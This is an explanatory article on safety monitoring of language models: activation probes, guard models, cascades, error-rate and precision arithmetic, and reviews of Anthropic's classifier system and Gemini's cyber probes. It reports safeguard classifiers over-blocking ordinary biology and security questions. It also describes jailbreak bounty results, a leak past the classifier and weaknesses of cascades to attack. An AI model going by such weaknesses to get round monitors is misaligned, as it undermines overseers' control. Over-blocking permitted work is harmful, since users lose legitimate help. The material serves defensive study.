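# Monitoring model internals and checking outputs as added safety layers for language models

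## Where safety checks sit in a language model service, and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies that sell access to these models add safety software to keep them from giving serious help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Services usually screen what the user sends in, and many now also use detectors that read the numbers inside the model while it runs and automated checks on what it has produced. Examples include Anthropic's classifier system, Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyber misuse in Gemini, and OpenAI's activation classifiers and its monitoring of agents (models that act through software tools). Where a check sits in the service determines what information it has and what it can still prevent, so knowing its position helps in judging it.

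### The path of a request

When a user sends a prompt, the service splits it into tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. The first check that can run is an input classifier, which reads only the prompt. It has little information because there is no reply yet, but a refusal at this point prevents the user from seeing any of the reply. The model can start working before the classifier finishes. In the streaming design of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt goes to the main model and the checking model at the same time. The checking model assigns a safety label, and the surrounding framework decides whether to interrupt.

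Commonly, a check produces a label or a score, and a separate policy turns it into an action. The policy can block (refuse, or cut the reply off), pause (hold a reply or an action until a person or another system has reviewed it), escalate (send the case to a check that uses more resources), or only record the score.

Meanwhile the model runs a forward pass over the prompt, in which the tokens go through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes them on. An activation is the list of numbers computed for one token at one layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of research tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, reads activations at three places in every layer: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the following step, which processes each token separately; and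 the residual stream, which is the running total passed to the next layer. Safety detectors mostly read the residual stream.

The model processes the prompt before it produces the first word of the reply, so a detector on the activations can also assess the prompt before generation begins. *PGuard* (2026), a detector from Alibaba that attaches to an otherwise unchanged model, does this and then continues scoring during the reply. The model runs once for each new token, and each run produces new activations and a new risk score. The application can report a high score, interrupt the reply or steer it. It can also request a score only every few tokens to save computation, on the reasoning that risk shows up in phrases and passages more than in single tokens.

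Checking during generation has two drawbacks. First, the check has no access to tokens that the model has yet to write. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as the reason streaming guards stop sensitive but innocent replies and miss some harmful ones. Second, a service cannot take back what the user has already read. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study, researchers cut each blocked reply at the token where the classifier would have halted it and examined the text before the cut. The halt came too late in 1.17% of the attempts to extract harmful information. An evaluation that records only whether the classifier eventually flagged the reply would miss these failures.

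An output verifier is any automated check on text or an action that the model has produced. It can run once the model has finished a reply or proposed an action, such as sending an email. It can block or pause a reply that is still on the server or an email that has not been sent. If the text has already streamed to the user's screen, the service can only record the verdict, escalate it or cut off the rest of the conversation. Some verifiers read only the output. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which helps when a reply looks harmless without it. The exchange classifier that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) first assesses the prompt by itself, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as they arrive.

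The last place to run a check is on the runtime log, which stores text, tool actions, monitor scores and sometimes the model's activations. A check on the log can use the whole session but runs too late to prevent anything in it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score the trace of each finished agent session and send flagged sessions to a human analyst. When the paper reports the share of hijacked sessions a detector caught, "caught" means identified afterwards. Later checks generally have more information but less power to intervene, which is a decent reason for a service to have checks at more than one point.

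### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. OpenAI calls its version an activation classifier. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

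Here a₁ to a_d are the d numbers of the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. For example, a made-up activation of (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, gives a sum of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.65. The probe would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Real activations have thousands of numbers. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the model and adjust the probe's weights until harmful texts score high and harmless ones score low.

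Designers differ on which activations to use. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses only the activations at the final token of the prompt. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read every token at the 31st of 80 layers and combine the results. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one list.

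Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The overhead in a live service is somewhat higher than the arithmetic suggests, because the service must also fetch the activations and report the scores without stalling the model. The *PGuard* detectors, which are more elaborate than a single weighted sum, had a measured overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% of total running time on a model with 122 billion parameters. The drawback of a probe is that it is tied to one model, because it depends on how that model arranges its activations. A check that reads only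 text can move to another model unchanged, as Duan points out.

### Checks that read text and actions

There are three main kinds of output verifier. One is the guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The first version of the guard model HaloGuard read the entire conversation and then wrote out a label. That is too slow to repeat at every token of a reply, so *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the written label with a weighted sum of the values in the guard's last layer. Each position in this type of language model depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a reply gives a verdict for every possible stopping point. The calculation is much like that of a linear probe, but its inputs come from the guard rather than from the model answering the user.

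An LLM judge is a general language model prompted, without special training, to assess another model's output. The same technique works on input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and read the decision from its answer. Rewriting a judge's instructions changes what it checks for. But a judge about as capable as the model it monitors may double the cost of the service.

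Executable checks are ordinary programs that run tests on the model's code, confirm that a form has the required fields, or compare a proposed tool call with a list of permitted ones. Each check gives a definite answer, but only about the property its author specified. A design can combine executable checks with other kinds. In one of the eleven studies that Abbasi and colleagues audited, rules and a list of allowed actions are applied first, followed by an LLM judge.

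### Counting the errors

Every check makes mistakes in two directions, and four rates describe them. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches. The false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful. (Some verifiers test whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful. For these the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate the share of right answers that it rejects.)

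All four depend on the threshold. Researchers who want a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold often report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The rate that matters most to the people who handle the alerts is precision, and the check alone does not determine it. Suppose that a share p of all exchanges is harmful (the prevalence), that the check has recall r, and that its false positive rate is f. Out of N exchanges it raises pr × N true alarms and (1 − p)f × N false ones. N cancels, which leaves

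precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When the share of harmful exchanges, p, is very small, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate, f, is also very small. In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%.

Even if the probe caught all 100 harmful exchanges, precision would rise only to about 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be true, the probe could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless exchanges. Computer security researchers identified this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, rather than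 the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what an intrusion detector can achieve.

Measurements on real detectors agree with the formula. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than one would expect among real sessions. One of their own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076 when attacks made up 2% of sessions, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a similar result for a single detector on three pools of data. Precision averaged 0.955 on the two pools where most or all cases were positive. On the third, where 10.5% were positive, it was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula had predicted. A claim that a detector is "95% precise" therefore means little without the prevalence in the test data. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark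 for monitors of language models, accordingly reports precision at a stated base rate.

The formula treats the false positive rate f as fixed, but f is an average over some mix of harmless cases and changes when the mix does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. A hospital or a security firm, whose staff routinely ask questions that sound harmful, might well face a much higher false positive rate than the service as a whole.

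Error rates also depend on what counts as one case. Evaluations of streaming checks, including *NExT-Guard* (2026), usually treat a reply as flagged if the check fires at any token, so longer replies offer more chances for a false alarm. If a check fired wrongly on one token in 100,000, independently each time, it would flag about 1% of harmless replies that are 1,000 tokens long. The true figure would probably be lower because scores at neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, but per-token and per-reply rates are still not comparable.

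### Two checks in sequence

A precision of 0.9% would be unacceptable if every alarm led to a refusal, but it may be tolerable if an alarm only leads to a closer look. In a cascade, a check that uses little computation reads everything and passes suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. As McKenzie and colleagues note, a false positive from the first check then uses extra computation but does not degrade the user's experience.

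Suppose the invented service adds a second check, with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate on the cases that the probe escalates.

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 200 | about 30% |

Precision rises from 0.9% to about 30%, while overall recall falls only to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The second check does well even though its false positive rate is higher than the probe's (2% against 1%), because the probe has already raised the prevalence nearly 90-fold among the exchanges it reads. It is also practical to run, since it reads only 10,089 exchanges, about 1% of the traffic.

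Designers can choose which cases to pass on to the more compute-intensive check. The example escalates every case that scores above a single threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues do, so the second check reviews all the cases that look suspicious. Kramár and colleagues use a probe that clears cases below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model.

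The calculation assumes that the errors of the two checks are independent, so that the second check performs as well on escalated cases as on ordinary traffic. This assumption matters much more for the number of false alarms than for the number of harmful exchanges caught. If the second check catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges overall, the two together must catch between 85 and 90, however their misses overlap. But the 9,999 harmless exchanges that reach the second check are all ones the probe misclassified, and if language models also tend to misclassify them, the second check's false positive rate on them could be far above 2%. At 20%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would drop to about 4%.

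Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers fail on different cases. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring* describes their errors as uncorrelated. Cunningham and colleagues claim only that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier correlate less than the scores of two separate classifiers. Their comparison used attempts to get past the safeguards, so it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms. It seems safest to treat independence as an optimistic starting assumption and to test the second check on cases that the first has escalated.

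The invented probe's 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate may also be optimistic. At that rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. "High-stakes" is a vaguer target than, say, a request for malware, so these figures may not apply to probes with more specific targets.

### What it costs to keep the record

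Rechecking old traffic, or finding out why a monitor missed something, requires a log, whose size depends almost entirely on whether it includes activations. For example, suppose a model has 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per layer, each stored in 2 bytes. The activations for one token take 60 × 5,000 × 2 = 600,000 bytes, or 600 KB, while a monitor score for that token takes 4 bytes. For an exchange of 1,000 tokens, the activations take 600 MB and the scores take 4 KB. For a million such exchanges, they take 600 terabytes and 4 gigabytes. Storing activations from only one layer would reduce the 600 terabytes to 10. Storing them from all three reading points in every layer would increase the total to 1,800 terabytes, if each point has the same width.

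Research projects store activations on this scale. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of them for the first Gemma Scope, a forerunner of the tools mentioned above, according to the technology news site Synced (2024). At 600 KB per token, that would hold around 37 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, which is a lot for a research archive but may not be much for a popular service. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when training probes that read one layer. They note that the storage needed grows with the number of layers, and think this is why the Anthropic team, whose probes read many layers, prefers to recompute activations from the model.

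A live probe doesn't need stored activations. Kramár and colleagues show that even a probe that takes a weighted average over all tokens can keep just two numbers for each of its components, updating them as each token arrives and then discarding the activation. A service that does this and logs only the final score can later see that the score was low, but it can't run an improved probe on the same exchange unless it also kept the text and can still run the same version of the model.

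## Anthropic's classifier system: a probe on every exchange and a second model for suspicious ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested four designs for its safety classifiers. The latest published design is a cascade much like the invented example above. A linear probe reads every exchange, and those with high scores go to a separate language model. Anthropic published compute, refusal and attack figures for all four designs, so readers can estimate what the probe contributed.

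### Separate classifiers for prompts and replies

The system began with *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal one works on most questions in a domain, so someone without expertise could use it to get help with every step of making a chemical weapon. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow (explaining school chemistry, for example) and what they should block (acquiring restricted chemicals). Language models then generated prompts and replies of both kinds to train the classifiers. The researchers can change the policy by editing the list and generating new data.

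Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on this data, one as an input classifier and the other as an output classifier. The output classifier read only the reply and estimated, at each token, the probability that the full reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the reply.

The prototype was robust but far too strict to use. In Anthropic's bounty programme, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it. No submission got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's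 chat service.

For the next version, the researchers added more permitted content to the constitution and recalibrated the thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

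Anthropic's later publications use 0.38% as the baseline for their improvements, but this is a fairly narrow measurement. It measures the increase in refusals beyond those Claude already made, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and covers only chemical weapons. With a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods gave a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

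The design could also miss harmful exchanges in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless alone, and better thresholds could not fix this.

### From one exchange classifier to a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. They ran their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 (a small model), on the reply as well, without training it for the new task. This used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

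To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first stage read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage model was about a third of that size. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software account for a factor of about 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first stage, a small model that read every exchange, used 77% of the 0.43 units, so further savings had to come mainly from that stage.

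### Testing probes against small models

In 2025, Anthropic had already looked for a first stage that needed less compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from people attacking an earlier system. The study covered only prompts, partly because they make up the great majority of the tokens a service processes.

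The way a probe combined information from different tokens mattered a lot. One version averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which needed only 0.6% of the guarded model's compute. The researchers think that in a long prompt the average drowns out a short dangerous passage. Another version computed a score at each token, kept a moving average of the scores and used its highest value. This probe performed between the classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. (The comparison concentrated on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a detector that flags more than that is of little use in production.)

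The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier. It did better than the probes and about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% of the guarded model's compute. They put the retrained layer's compute at 4.25% of the guarded model's and the moving-average probe's at 0.1%, but these figures are illustrative because the real ones depend on architectural details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

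In a cascade, the total cost on harmless traffic is

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of harmless cases that go on to the second. Suppose the first stage is a probe that costs 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second stage is as large as the guarded model, and 5% of cases reach it. The total is then 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the researchers cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

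The cascade sometimes did slightly better than its large second-stage classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors: the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones. This is some evidence that the two kinds of check differ in their false alarms as well as their misses. But nobody in this study attacked the probes directly, and the researchers warn that a cascade may be easier to attack, since a harmful prompt that gets past the weaker first stage never reaches the stronger one.

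### Training a probe for streaming

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues needed a probe that could run throughout the reply and stop it at any token. At each token, a linear probe computes a weighted sum, called a logit, which a sigmoid then converts into a score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a negative logit points towards harmless content.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and in a streaming system one false alarm ends the reply. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

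z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Here z_t is the logit at token t and z̄_t is the smoothed logit. They used M = 16, and much shorter and much longer windows did worse. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and the next one jumps to 8. By itself, that token would have a score above 0.999. The average is (15 × (−2) + 8) / 16 ≈ −1.4, so the smoothed score is only about 0.2. The smoothed logit rises above zero only if several tokens show evidence of harm.

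The training labels caused another problem because each one applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless passage before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening up in the harmful exchange and down in the harmless one. If the two cases were equally common, the probe would end up scoring the harmless opening at 0.5.

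The researchers solved this by giving some tokens more weight than others:

loss = Σ_t w_t × ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The term ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, −ln(score) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest where the smoothed logit is highest. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate there.

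In an invented example, an exchange has three smoothed logits, −4 and −4 in the opening and then 3. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average of the three penalties.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has scored it as the researchers want, low on the opening and high once the harm appears. The plain average still penalises the probe heavily for the low scores, while the weighted loss gives the opening almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as the plain average does. Giving every token in a harmful exchange a low score wouldn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to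 1. A harmful exchange with a logit of −4 throughout would have a loss of about 4.

In the live system, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding window:

m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1)

The new average m_t mixes the latest logit with the previous average, in a proportion set by α. The service stores only one number between tokens, whereas a window would require the last 16 logits. If α were 0.12, a value chosen here for illustration, the jump from −2 to 8 would raise the average only to −0.8. The researchers did not try training with the moving average, because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

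Anthropic's researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people the company pays to attack its systems, who had not contributed to the training data. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and the probe did best with both. Its best results came from using all the layers, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It beat the smaller of the two external classifiers and nearly matched the one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5.

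This is a strong result for a weighted sum, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the detector fired at any point, even if the model had already output some harmful text. They cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover the very long inputs on which Google DeepMind found that probes can fail.

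### Recomputing the cost of the probe

A probe on all layers does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. That makes 2 × layers × width operations per token, where width is the length of the activation at each layer. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues used 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives the 377,000 operations quoted earlier.

These dimensions look wrong. A language model usually has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so 46 layers and a width of 4,096 would give about 9 billion, a third of the expected 27 billion. Gemma 3 27B is usually listed with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives about 21.5 billion. That is much closer, and the estimate should be low because the formula leaves out the vocabulary table and assumes narrower layers than Gemma has.

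With the larger dimensions, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations per token, 77% more than the published estimate. The small external model in the comparison needs about 8 billion, or about 12,000 times as many as the probe instead of 21,000 times. The correction makes no practical difference, because the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token and the probe adds around 0.001% to that.

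### Combining the two scores

In the final design, a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, again a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The classifier's verdict does not replace the probe's. The system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2.0 (a score of 0.88) and the classifier gives −3.0 (a score of 0.05). Then z_final = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. With a cut-off at 0, the system would let the exchange through. If the classifier logit were −2.0 instead, the sum would be +0.20 and the system would refuse. The classifier logit must be below about −2.4 to outweigh a probe logit of 2.0. Combining the scores with the same weights, instead of the logits, would give 0.51 in the original example,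 just above the equivalent cut-off of 0.5. Using logits gives more influence to the more confident detector.

It may seem odd to keep the probe's logit once a larger model has read the exchange. The reason is that an average of two detectors is more accurate than either only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of both have variance s² and correlation ρ, the error of their equally weighted average has variance

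s² × (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes 25%. (The same arithmetic limits what a panel of LLM judges can achieve if its members tend to make the same mistakes.)

Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only a little. This fits the lower correlation between the probe and an external classifier, and it makes sense because the external classifiers are both language models that read the same text, whereas the probe uses the internal computations of the model writing the reply. The errors are still unlikely to be fully independent, because the researchers trained the probe on scores from another text classifier and it may have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes.

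The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported the results, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights worked almost as well for combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier, so the benefit of combining them probably doesn't depend on tuning the weights.

The combined score helps only with exchanges that the probe escalates. This is a good reason to set the escalation threshold low, even though more harmless traffic then reaches the second stage.

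### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with the three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the rate per million red-team queries with a 95% Poisson interval.

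| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

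The saving in compute is the clearest result. The final system's figures come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system needs about 0.055 units on the scale used earlier, roughly an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43, which matches the table. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the total overhead would be roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model.

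Out of every million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, or one in 110 of those escalated. Anthropic calls this 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the trial measured the share of all traffic that the system flagged. Some of the 500 would presumably be harmful, so wrongful refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure doesn't measure the system's precision or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

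The final system refuses about 500 exchanges per million, 39% more than the two-stage cascade's 360. An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gave the cascade's 0.036% as the refusal rate of the production-grade system and presented the probes as a further exploration. Moving to the probe seems to have cut compute by a factor of eight while modestly increasing refusals. However, the systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

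Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The drop is only 32% from the 0.073% in the table, which is the rate for the researchers' own implementation of separate classifiers. The 32% seems the better measure of what the new design achieved, because the 0.38% came from a different constitution and a small sample.

The single vulnerability in the last row is only weak evidence of robustness. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Finding one is then compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.57. At 0.025 there would be a 2.5% chance of finding one or more, and at 5.57 a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives a rate of 0.1 to 28.1 per million queries, a range that includes the observed rates of all the other systems.

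Comparing the systems directly gives a similar result. If the final system and the two-stage cascade had the same true vulnerability rate, the final system would do at least this well relative to the cascade about half the time. If it had the same true rate as the separate classifiers, it would do at least this well relative to them about 15% of the time. Red-teamers would have had to make about 635,000 queries and still find only one vulnerability to bring the top of the final system's interval below the cascade's observed rate.

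The evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4% to 5% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the evidence, because the vulnerabilities aren't independent (one skilled attacker can find several related ones) and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the target questions between campaigns.

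Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not conclusive. No attack in the two-stage cascade's bounty programme got every question answered in full detail either, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Figures from later deployments

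In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to it. If a classifier flags a request, the service usually passes it to a less capable Opus model instead of refusing, so a false positive disrupts the user less. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* links these filters to the system in Anthropic's two classifier papers. In its own account, Anthropic describes the filters as smaller AI systems and does not mention a probe, so it is unclear how closely they follow the published design.

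According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected these classifiers to switch fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. That limit is far higher than the earlier 0.05%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because a session can contain many exchanges. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges. The new safeguards also covered more subjects, including cybersecurity.

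Rates for particular users could be much higher than the average. A reporter for Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?", and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw the switch on every task in the ProgramBench benchmark.

Much of this was deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to define exemptions for harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%.

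*Redeploying Fable 5* reports that Anthropic also trained a new version of its classifiers to block behaviour from a reported bypass, even though the behaviour involved only routine defensive security work.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The head of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model's abilities in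 that area had grown.

Anthropic's explanation suggests that interventions fell by 85% both because the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones and because the company narrowed its safety margin to allow more. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no false negative rate from before or after the change. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that users are interrupted less often, but weak evidence about whether the classifier misses more than it used to.

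## Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyber misuse in Gemini

Google DeepMind has added probes to public versions of its Gemini models to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers compared many probe designs and included tests on prompts of about a million tokens, where simple probes miss nearly every attack. They selected a design adapted from one that McKenzie and colleagues introduced for a broader task.

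### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as when the user wants medical or investment advice. They trained their probes on synthetic messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It generated situations with high or low stakes, then wrote messages about them in various tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed messages in which a word like "trivial" revealed the label, since a probe could learn to detect the word instead of the stakes.

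The probes read activations from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested them on six other datasets, mostly of real text, including medical records, posts about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

This is a good result for probes trained only on synthetic text, but the test was easier than live traffic would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers also discarded ambiguous test cases, which a live service can't do.

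Adding 32 real labelled conversations from the target datasets clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not fine-tune any language models on the same examples, so those models might have improved as much.

McKenzie and colleagues claim that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a language-model monitor. They estimate that a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token and that their best type of probe needs 16,384, a ratio of about 980,000. However, they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for the language model but as one for the probe. Counting them as two for both gives 32,768 operations for the probe, and the ratio is still about 490,000.

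More importantly, the probe matches these monitors only on AUC. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while a prompted 8-billion-parameter model caught more. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor if false positives directly affected users.

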